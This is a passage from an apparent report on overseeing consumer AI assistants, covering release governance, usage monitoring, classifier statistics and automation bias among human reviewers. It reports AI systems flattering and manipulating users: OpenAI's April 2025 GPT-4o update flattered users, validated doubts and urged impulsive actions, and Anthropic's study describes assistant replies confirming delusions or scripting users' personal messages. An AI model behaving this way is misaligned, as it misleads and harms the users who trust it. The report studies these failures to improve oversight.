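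Next, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers assigned 460 to work alone, 474 to use the fair AI and 477 to use the generic one. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose did more sums or returned more money. Those with the generic AI knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Those working alone tended to favour women, while those using the fair AI showed no such preference and those using the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality.

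Yet even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They departed from the AI's grades partly to favour the kinds of people they already preferred. A company that counted overrides would have found many here and almost none in Poland, but neither count would have shown whether the decisions were fair.

The finding about company interests rests on much less evidence. After the experiment, 13 volunteers took part in interviews and small workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that professionals "often prioritised company interests over fairness" without mentioning how few took part. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show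 how common this attitude is, and the experiment did not vary employer pressure. The attitude is still plausible, and a company should expect some of its overseers to share it. The volunteers also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, which an employer can provide cheaply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's accounts of its sycophantic GPT-4o update show that the people in charge of a release can hear a doubt and still go ahead. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller account and covers events before and after the launch.

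The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's pre-release behaviour tests generally looked good, as did the A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but no release test measured sycophancy.

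OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was not meeting its expectations. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took around 24 hours. The following Friday, OpenAI wrote that the model had flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

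The programmer Simon Willison thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers (Willison, 2025). He is probably right about this release, but his point is harder to turn into a rule. OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they often did, a rule that any doubt stops a release would stop many harmless updates too. A more workable rule would delay a release over an unexplained doubt until someone has turned the doubt into a test and run it. Here, the test could have been telling the model both sides of the same quarrel.

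OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI did not say who would decide whether to block a launch, or whether an executive who wanted to launch could overrule that person.

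### Growth targets

The same question arises at the example company, where the potential loss of revenue makes it harder to answer. Suppose all of its million users pay $10 a month, and removing the "one more thing" farewell would reduce renewals by 1%. The company would lose $100,000 in the first month. Because that loss would appear in the product manager's results, while the benefit to users would go unrecorded unless someone had set out to measure it, even a well-meaning manager could keep the farewell.

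Growth and oversight don't always conflict, since an app's needy goodbye messages also put users off. The two conflict most over features that users like, such as flattery.

Overseers can have harmful targets as well. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets may reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. If the company paid reviewers per closed case, the quickest way to earn more would be to mark every case harmless.

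The company can reduce these conflicts by not tying overseers' pay to renewals, and by giving the product manager a second target, such as reducing the number of users who say they have tried and failed to cut down. It can't remove the conflicts entirely, because everyone on the payroll depends on the company's income, and overseers who own shares have a further reason to want growth.

### Reporting lines, vetoes and expert councils

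A separate reporting line means the people who run the product don't set the overseers' pay or decide their promotions. The Digital Services Act already requires something like this of very large platforms, whose compliance officers must be independent of operations. This separation protects the overseers' freedom to act, but it can also leave them less informed. A product team may stop inviting the person who keeps objecting, or mention a new feature only when it is finished. The overseers should therefore attend product meetings and have their own access to logs and test results, while answering to someone outside the product team.

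A release veto gives an overseer's objection a definite effect, which the doubts of OpenAI's testers lacked. But it can also delay a useful update, including one that fixes a safety problem. The overseer may use the veto less often if every use leads to a dispute, and may be blamed for any harm that follows a release they allowed. The company can limit these problems by tying the veto to the failure limits it wrote down before testing. If the overseer has a doubt that no limit covers, the company could give them a short delay to investigate.

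Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to write reports discourages people from overriding a system. If so, whoever wants to go ahead with a release over an objection should write the long explanation, and the overseer should need only a few lines to stop the release.

Critics of expert councils usually object that advisers without a veto change little. The case of Ofqual, Britain's exam regulator, gives this objection some support. In 2020, Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

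But a veto would not automatically make a council effective. A group of outside psychologists that meets four times a year would know too little about each weekly update to approve it. It can still help define dependence, set the failure limits and identify groups of users that the company has overlooked. For that work, the right to see the data, publish its advice and receive a written answer may be more useful than a veto. A council that has none of these rights, and whose members have signed nondisclosure agreements, has little influence.

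A firm with a dozen employees can't staff three separate layers, so one person may have to work in two of them. The firm can still give the power to stop a release to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the release, if necessary an outside director.

### Who may do what

The example company could fit its whole arrangement on one page. The time limits below are illustrative, and a company should adjust them to how quickly its product can do harm. Stopping something should require less authority than restarting it, because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than leaving a harmful feature running. The product manager can therefore propose changes and make the product safer at any time, but cannot restart anything an overseer has stopped.

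| Who | What they see | How often | What they may do without asking | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty reviewer (real-time) | Urgent flags and user reports, with the relevant part of the conversation | Continuously, in shifts | Stop replies in one conversation; start the crisis protocol; switch off companion-like features for one user for 24 hours | Head of oversight |
| Head of oversight (systemic) | Trends, random samples, test results and everything reviewers pass on | Weekly; daily for two weeks after a release | Switch off a feature for everyone; restore the previous model; delay a release for up to seven days to investigate a doubt | Board, in writing |
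| Compliance officer (compliance) | Complaints, logs, test results and records of past interventions | Monthly and before every release | Block a release that would break the law or exceed a written failure limit; order a correction by a set date | Board, in writing, for the company's own limits; nobody in the company for legal duties |
| Expert council (advisory) | The same aggregate data and test results as the head of oversight | Quarterly and before major launches | Publish its advice; demand a written answer within 14 days | Nobody; the advice does not bind the company |
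| Board (in command) | Every block, delay and unresolved objection, alongside the growth figures | Quarterly; within two days when there is a dispute | Decide whether the assistant should offer companionship at all; overrule a block or delay, except on legal duties, with published reasons | Regulators and courts, within their powers |

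## Monitoring a system in use

The head of oversight can switch off a feature for everyone, but only if she learns that it is doing harm. She has to combine several signals to find out, because each misses something important.

### What each signal can show

| Signal | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement metrics | How much people use the product, and sudden changes | Why they use it, and whether they want to |
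| Conversation classifiers | How often a defined behaviour appears in chats | Life outside the chat, and behaviour nobody has defined |
| User surveys | Distress, regret, failed attempts to cut down | People who don't answer, and effects people don't notice |
| Complaints | Specific harms, including ones nobody predicted | How common a harm is, and harm that pleases the user |
| Long-running comparisons with users who lack a feature | Whether the feature causes a change | Rare harms, unless the groups are very large |

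Companies usually treat rising use as success, and for most users that is probably right. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of task over time, and calls this adoption "widening and deepening". Lena's 26 visits a day would raise the same figures, so an overseer should look at the heaviest users separately and check for signs of conflict, such as messages sent just after a goodbye.

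Watch time on a video feed is similarly ambiguous, because it rises both when the recommendations improve and when viewers can't stop. The company can ask a small random sample of viewers whether their last half hour was worth it, then compare the answers with watch time for each type of video. A type that people watch for hours and then regret deserves a closer look.

Surveys can also reveal who the users are. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a survey in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had used it for help with their mental health. Among those in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. Usage logs would not have identified the distressed group. However, the survey can't show whether AI made anyone's mental health worse.

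User complaints are most useful for finding harms that nobody thought to look for. For example, a woman might report that the assistant keeps urging her to leave her husband, which no classifier checks for. But few users complain, and those who are being flattered have no reason to.

### Withholding a feature from some users

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who don't get a feature that everyone else gets. It works like an A/B test but lasts for months, and the company measures more than whether people like the product.

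Holdouts are especially useful for recommenders, where it is hard to tell whether the system discovered a taste or created it. Suppose a video service gives 1% of its users a varied feed that does not learn from their clicks. After six months, the service shows everyone the same varied selection for a day. If users of the ordinary feed click on more angry political videos than the holdout group does, the recommender has changed what they click on, because the groups were alike at the start.

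The comparison may still understate the effect. If the ordinary feed rewards anger, video makers will produce more angry videos, and some of those will reach the holdout group too. The company also has to follow everyone it assigned to either group, including people who quit, because the people the feature harmed may have been the first to leave.

Detecting changes in rare harms requires large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a harm has doubled from 0.15% to 0.30% of users, the company needs about 15,700 people in each group. The company can reasonably withhold a chatbot's memory or playful personality from that many people, but not its crisis protocol.

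### Messages, conversations and users over time

A classifier that checks each message can react quickly. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests one designed to detect parasocial relationships (one-sided attachments to a character). The researchers had Claude write 30 dialogues: ten parasocial, ten sycophantic but not parasocial, and ten that were neither. After each message, a model judged the conversation up to that point five times.

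When all five judgments had to agree, the method caught every parasocial dialogue and flagged no others. When a majority was enough, it also flagged six sycophantic dialogues. When a single judgment was enough, it flagged nine sycophantic dialogues and three ordinary ones. Even the perfect result is weak evidence for live use, because finding no false alarms in 20 harmless dialogues is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 14%. The method also processed about ten times as much text as a standard chatbot.

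Analysing whole conversations reveals patterns such as flattery that builds up over fifty exchanges, but it can't identify someone who returns every hour, because each visit looks harmless on its own. Detecting that pattern requires following a user over time, and few methods for detecting dependence do this. None of the open models that Nguyen and colleagues tested could reliably detect compulsive return. OpenAI introduced safety summaries to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, but initially limited them to self-harm and harm to others.

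False alarms accumulate when a company tracks users across conversations. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless conversations, and its errors are independent. Someone with five conversations a week has a 2.5% chance of at least one false flag. The paralegal who checks 26 citations a day has 130 conversations in a working week and a 48% chance. A rule that marks a user after one flag would therefore pick out heavy users, whether or not anything was wrong. The company should look at the share of a person's conversations that are flagged, and whether that share is growing.

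In a recommender, the corresponding levels are the single video, the session and months of viewing. One video about dieting is harmless, but a feed that shows a 15-year-old forty of them every evening may harm her, and a classifier that rates videos one at a time would approve all forty.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public example of conversation-level monitoring. It analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic.

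In the study, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's real values, so the study mainly measures potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. Anthropic estimates that roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations has severe potential for reality distortion. The other two severe rates in the table come from an unofficial summary, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*.

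| Kind of distortion | How it can arise | Severe example | Severe potential | Harm observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant supports false beliefs | Confirming that relatives and intelligence agencies are stalking the user | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgment | The user hands over judgments of right and wrong | Calling a partner "toxic" and telling the user to leave | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
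| Action | The user hands over personal decisions | Writing every message to a love interest, with instructions on when to send it | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Observed harm from action distortion is slightly more common than severe potential because the researchers also looked for harm in moderate cases.

They used Clio, a tool that lets staff study conversations without reading them:

1. A small model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233 of them, or 7.35%.
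2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for the three kinds of potential. It also rated four "amplifying factors": treating the AI as an authority, attachment, reliance and vulnerability.
3. The same model described the relevant behaviour in the conversations.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group with illustrative phrases instead of verbatim quotes.

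To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74% of these 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. The second figure is generous, since it counts "moderate" as correct for a severe case. The conversations were all in English, and the researchers had deliberately included many severe ones, so the check can't establish how often the model raises false alarms in ordinary traffic. In a separate check, the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full ratings marked as moderate or severe on at least one scale.

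One obvious error was that the scale for treating the AI as an authority also picked up users who made the AI call *them* "Master". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. The figures are good enough to show that severe cases are rare, but a company shouldn't base an alarm on the difference between 0.07% and 0.08%.

#### Where the risk was concentrated

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on society and culture or on health and wellness. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average across all conversations therefore reflects programming more than personal advice.

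Other products have a different mix of subjects. Faisal (2026) reports in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* that the New York Times cited a document that puts life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations. Nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. A company should measure each subject separately, because a change in the mix can change the overall rate of flagged conversations. Suppose 8% of relationship conversations and 1% of all others are flagged. If relationship conversations grow from 5% to 10% of use, the overall rate rises from 1.35% to 1.7%, even though the assistant behaves as before.

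A company that tracked only severe cases would also give the least attention to the kind of distortion that was most common overall. Action distortion was the rarest kind at the severe level, but the researchers' summaries draw on 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for it, compared with 7,200 for reality distortion.

About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability. Disempowerment potential and observed harm both tended to rise with each amplifying factor. Authority and attachment were most strongly linked to observed harm, so signs of attachment can help an overseer decide where to look for it.

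#### Potential and observed harm

The researchers counted harm only when a conversation contained evidence of it. For reality distortion, the evidence was that a user had adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. For action distortion, the evidence was often regret, with users who had sent messages that Claude wrote coming back and saying things like "it wasn't me".

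Sharma and colleagues think these counts are probably too low, because many people never return to describe what happened. That is likely, but the counts could also be too high. The researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to refine these classifiers with, and a user's account of an event doesn't prove that Claude caused it.

#### The trend and users' approval

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, increasing sharply around June 2025. It also became more common within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the trend.

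The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it built up over several months. Users may also have become more willing to disclose their troubles. Or better models may have made fewer simple mistakes, so fewer people left ratings about them and personal conversations made up more of the sample. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

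For all three kinds, users approved more often of conversations with moderate or severe potential than of conversations in general. Approval was above average even when a user had clearly adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values. Ratings and complaints could therefore alert a company to the man who regrets messaging his ex-wife, but not to the man who now believes his colleagues are spying on him. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

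### OpenAI's estimates of emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) defines emotional reliance as including exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimates that attachment to ChatGPT may be heightened in 0.15% of weekly users, and that 0.03% of messages show signs of this. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be 1.2 million people.

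The estimate is worded more loosely than the definition, so not all of the 1.2 million people have seen their relationships or work suffer. The figure also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. OpenAI counted users and messages while Anthropic counted conversations, and the two companies were looking for different things.

More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with this work. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. This doesn't show that clinicians would agree on which users are emotionally reliant. OpenAI also estimated that its update had cut ChatGPT's unsatisfactory replies to signs of emotional reliance by about 80%, but this doesn't show that fewer people became reliant.

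For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in past conversations, then used automatic labels to forecast how often the model would break the rules. OpenAI predicted that disallowed replies on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, but cautioned that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, reports a harder test in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies over a long conversation. On emotional reliance, 96.1% of the new Sol model's replies followed the rules, compared with 98.9% for the model then in use, a difference OpenAI considered small. On self-harm, the score fell from 96.7% to 90.1%, a statistically significant drop. But experiments with live users showed no increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may have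 been unrealistic, or the live experiments may not have been sensitive enough to detect rare failures. Until a company knows which, it shouldn't treat the more reassuring result as conclusive.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI built the test from difficult cases and says the results are not an estimate of how often problems occur in normal use.

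### Detecting a small rise in a rare problem

Suppose 0.10% of conversations with the example company's assistant show emotional overreliance, and the head of oversight wants to know if the prevalence rises to 0.12%. That would mean 1,000 more such conversations a week. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of conversations she needs in each period is

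n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.0010 and p₂ is 0.0012. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The answer is about 431,000 conversations before the change and another 431,000 after it.

This assumes a perfect classifier. A real one might flag 90% of true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly leave 99.5% of harmless conversations unflagged (its specificity). If 1,000 of a million conversations are true cases, the classifier flags 900 of them, along with 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless ones. That makes 5,895 flags, which gives a measured prevalence of 0.59% when the true figure is 0.10%. Only 15% of the flags are correct, a share known as the positive predictive value.

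If the company knows both error rates, it can correct the estimate:

true prevalence = (reported rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

= (0.5895% − 0.5%) ÷ (0.90 − 0.005) = 0.10%

The correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If the specificity were actually 99.4%, the classifier would flag 0.69% of conversations and the formula would give 0.21%, more than double the true prevalence. At 99.6%, the formula would give a negative prevalence. Checking 50 conversations, or even 5,000, can't measure specificity accurately enough to prevent these errors.

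A more practical method is to have people check a random sample of the flagged conversations. If they confirm 15.3% of a sample of 2,000, the company multiplies the 0.59% flag rate by 15.3% and divides by the 90% sensitivity, which again gives 0.10%. The margin of error from sampling is about 0.01 percentage points. At five minutes per conversation, checking the sample takes about 167 hours.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because only about one in 10,000 unflagged conversations is a missed case. The company could instead ask survey respondents who report a problem for permission to check whether the classifier flagged their conversations.

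False alarms also make changes harder to detect. With this classifier, if the true rate rises from 0.10% to 0.12%, the reported rate rises only from 0.590% to 0.607%. Detecting that change takes about 2.9 million conversations per period, nearly seven times as many as with a perfect classifier. Even that may be too few, because several conversations can come from the same person, and these add less information than conversations with different people.

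### The privacy cost

In this kind of monitoring, software and sometimes people examine messages about affairs, illnesses and suicidal thoughts. The GDPR gives special protection to health information, and a label that marks a named user as dependent may itself be health information. The messages also concern people who never agreed to the monitoring, such as Lena's mother.

Aggregation limits what staff see. As in Clio, software can process the conversations while employees receive only counts and summaries of groups, and the company can hide any group with fewer than, say, 50 users. Aggregated data is enough to track how common a problem is, but not to help an individual. Someone still has to read conversations to check the classifier against human judgment. Sharma and colleagues state that they viewed no user data without permission, and they validated their classifiers on conversations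 users submitted as feedback.

Asking for consent gives users more control but can distort the results if people who agree differ from those who refuse. For its July forecast, OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. Suppose 60% of the example company's users agree to analysis, and overreliance appears in 0.10% of their conversations and 0.30% of everyone else's. The true overall rate would be 0.18%, but the company would report 0.10%. The company can reduce this risk by asking for consent separately from the terms of service and letting people who refuse keep all their features.

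Short retention limits the damage from a leak, but it also erases the history that reveals slow changes. For this reason, Anthropic's researchers had to use rated conversations to study their trend over time. A company that deletes the text also can't apply a better classifier to old conversations. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its tools keep changing. Running the old and new classifiers side by side for a month would at least show how much of a jump in the results comes from the change of tool.

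The example company could delete the text after 30 days and keep only anonymous weekly counts for longer. To follow people over months, it could recruit several thousand adults who agree to share their histories and answer surveys, and who can leave at any time. This panel wouldn't represent everyone, but it would let the company learn how dependence develops without keeping intimate records of a million people.

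### A schedule with alarm thresholds

The company should set its alarm thresholds in advance, as it does its failure limits for a release, and allow for chance variation. If it runs 20 checks a week at the usual 5% significance level, it can expect an average of one false alarm a week, and people will soon ignore the alarms. If it waits for a change of three standard deviations, the same checks should produce a false alarm about once every four months.

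With 3 million independent conversations a week, chance alone would move the reported rate of 0.590% by about 0.004 percentage points, so the alarm would go off at 0.603%. The real rate varies more, because the same people return and the rate shifts with the seasons. The company should measure that variation over several quiet months and adjust the threshold.

An alarm should also go off when a rate suddenly falls, since the classifier may have stopped working. The monthly check of flags helps explain a rise. If overreliance has become more common, reviewers will confirm a larger share of the flags, but if the classifier is making more mistakes, they will confirm a smaller share.

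The thresholds below are illustrative, and a video service would apply the last row.

| How often | What the company checks | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | Signs of suicidal intent or immediate danger | A single case |
| Daily for two weeks after a release | Messages sent after a goodbye, compared with users who still have the old version | 10% more on two days in a row |
| Weekly | Share of conversations flagged for overreliance, overall and by subject | 0.603% overall, against a usual 0.590%; three standard deviations for any subject |
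| Weekly | Complaints about manipulation or being unable to stop | 34, against a usual 20; or three about the same kind of reply |
| Monthly | Share of 2,000 randomly chosen flags that reviewers confirm | Below 13% or above 18%, against a usual 15% |
| Quarterly | Survey of at least 5,300 users on failed attempts to cut down | A rise from 3% to 4% |
| Every six months | Well-being, time with other people and failed attempts to cut down, compared with the holdout | The results can't rule out a harm larger than the limit set before release |
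| Monthly, for a video feed | Share of viewers who get more than half their videos on one sensitive subject, such as dieting | 10% above the same figure for the holdout |

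## Reviewing flagged conversations and users

The head of oversight can learn from an alarm about a rising rate that the assistant may have changed, but not what to do about any one user. To decide that, someone has to read part of what the user wrote and judge whether the classifier was right.

The company needs separate queues for urgent and slow-developing cases. If a user may be at immediate risk of suicide, a reviewer has to look within minutes and can often judge from a few messages. A case of growing dependence on the assistant can wait several days, but the reviewer needs to see weeks of the user's activity. In a single queue, urgent cases would always come first, and reviewers might never get to the slower ones.

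### The urgent queue

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets a brief message that gives the general reason but does not include the chat.

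According to OpenAI's help page, a conversation goes to these reviewers only if the user has received the notice. This is fair to the user, but someone who wants to hide their plans may take back what they wrote before a reviewer reads it. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how often reviewers reject a flag or how many emergencies the monitoring misses, so readers can't judge from it how well the arrangement works.

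The example company could set a limit of 15 minutes. The reviewer would see the flagged message, the conversation around it and any earlier urgent flags. She could close the case, start the crisis protocol or call the clinician on duty. She would record the time, her choice and the words she based it on. Fifteen minutes is a long time for someone in danger, so the assistant's reply has to offer crisis help at once.

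### A flag on Lena

Lena's case belongs in the slow queue. The time limits in the table are illustrative.

| Step | Information | Time limit | Choices | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Her last 30 days of conversations, the longest history the company keeps | Runs weekly | Flag or no flag | Score, classifier version, the passages behind the flag |
| First reviewer | Those passages, a random sample of her other conversations and a chart of her visits, without her name or the score | Three working days | Harmless, possible dependence, urgent, cannot tell | The choice and two sentences of reasons, entered before the score appears |
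| Second reviewer | The same material, without the first reviewer's answer | One week | The same | The same |
| Psychologist | Both judgments, the score and any earlier case | Two weeks | Close the case, ask Lena, or pass it on for a response | Reasons, who decided, and when the company will delete the file |

Either reviewer can move the case to the urgent queue at any time. The first reviewer can't choose "dependent", because the strongest evidence, such as the warning from Lena's manager, is not in the logs. At most, he can say that her use looks worrying enough to ask her about it.

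He also can't read everything. At 26 visits a day, Lena has about 780 conversations in a month, and he has ten minutes. Software has to choose what he sees, and if it picked only the passages that triggered the flag, nearly anyone would look dependent. The random sample shows him what the rest of her use is like.

### How many reviewers the company needs

Suppose the weekly check covers all 1 million users, and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, show emotional overreliance. The classifier catches 90% of these and leaves 99% of the other users unflagged. It therefore flags 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly. The table compares this with a classifier that leaves 99.9% of the other users unflagged.

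| | 99% specificity | 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per week | 11,335 | About 2,350 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 12% | 57% |
| Hours of review, at ten minutes per flag | 1,889 | 391 |
| Reviewers, at 30 review hours a week each | 63 | 13 |
| Overreliant users the classifier misses | 150 | 150 |

Improving the classifier by less than one percentage point saves the company 50 salaries. With the worse classifier, 13 reviewers could either review about a fifth of the flags, leaving more than 1,000 of the 1,350 correctly flagged users waiting, or spend two minutes on each flag, which is too little time to read much.

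The better classifier misses the same 150 people, because specificity depends only on users who are not overreliant. It might miss more in practice, because the easiest way to raise specificity is to require stronger signs before flagging anyone. If that lowered sensitivity to 70%, the classifier would miss 450 people. The missed users are unlikely to be a random sample of overreliant users. They may write very little, or show their dependence mainly in neglected work and friendships. Even 90% sensitivity is an optimistic assumption for someone like Lena, because compulsive return is hard to detect.

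Reviewers will also miss some overreliant users. If they wrongly dismiss one in five correct flags, they will miss another 270, more than the classifier did. This mistake is easy to make when only 12% of flags are correct, because a reviewer who marked every case harmless would be right 88% of the time.

The classifier will flag many of the same people again the following week. The company could skip anyone it has reviewed in the past four weeks, unless their score jumps. If the classifier always flagged the same users, this would reduce the number of reviewers needed from 63 to about 16. But someone whose dependence deepens gradually could wait a month for another review.

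### How a machine's suggestion changes a reviewer's judgment

A reviewer who knows what the classifier decided may stop judging independently. This automation bias was strong in the mammography experiment that the EDPS cites. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues first showed 27 radiologists ten mammograms with correct suggestions from a supposed AI, then 40 more, 12 of them with wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

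*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the comparison as strong but warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The company's reviewers would also face a different mix of errors, mostly false alarms, on which the evidence is less consistent.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers called a scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. The very experienced readers didn't change their ratings. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot with ten mammogram readers. False prompts didn't have this effect there, and readers cleared healthy cases more often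 with the AI than without it.

The same pilot found a much larger problem with cancers the AI had failed to mark. The readers' median detection rate for these fell from 71% to 39%, and eye-tracking showed that they fixated on the images slightly less. A "not flagged" label could similarly make a reviewer skim a conversation that deserves attention.

Explaining the machine's reasons may not help reviewers catch its mistakes. In one experiment, 220 US physicians received simulated AI advice on chest X-rays, with either a box around the suspicious area or a typical example of the disease for comparison. When the advice was correct, the physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with examples, a difference that chance could explain. Boxes also made physicians quicker to go along with the advice, whether or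 not it was right. Highlighting the sentences that triggered a flag could likewise save reviewers time on correct flags without protecting them from mistaken ones.

The bias also appears outside medicine. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, but they also made fewer false corrections, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A review form that takes one click for "harmless" and a page of reasons for "possible dependence" would similarly tempt reviewers to choose "harmless". This is why both choices in Lena's case require two sentences.

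Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, but it was only £0.75, so a larger one might work. Participants also caught 82% of spelling errors and wrong digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules of the task. The 31% is more worrying for the company, because judging dependence mostly means applying a definition.

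### Evidence from people who label conversations

Reviewers may lean even more on a machine in cases like Lena's, where no later diagnosis will show who was right.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied a task closer to the company's. They asked 410 people to label themes in excerpts from community conversations, with five people reading each excerpt. A majority of the five chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they couldn't see its suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they could. Seeing the suggestions made people more confident but did not save time.

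This could make the monthly check, in which reviewers confirm a sample of flags, unreliable. GPT-4's answers scored 0.47 out of 1 for accuracy against the unaided labels, but the same answers scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. A company that lets reviewers see the classifier's label will overestimate its classifier's accuracy.

Seeing the same suggestion also makes reviewers agree with each other more often. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose was 8% when they worked unaided and 38% when the labels were already highlighted on the screen. Two reviewers who both see the classifier's score therefore don't provide independent opinions.

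Reviewers who don't see the automatic label can reject a large share of a system's flags. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), two people checked 120 automatic labels on an AI agent's statements in business chats. They confirmed all 60 "supported" labels, but one reviewer confirmed only 32 of the 60 "unsupported" labels and the other only 30. The reviewers agreed with each other in 95% of cases, so differences in personal judgment probably don't fully explain the rejections.

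Agreement is much harder to reach on psychological harm. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, clinicians rated how concerning a chatbot's replies were. Two clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at only 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. An automated judge's ratings correlated slightly better with a clinician's, at 0.49. The judge was therefore about as consistent as a second clinician on this task, but that doesn't show that either was right.

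The experiments show that reviewers should make their own judgment before they see the label. But none of the participants were employees who reviewed companion chats for dependence shift after shift, so the results can't show how many users like Lena a trained team would miss.

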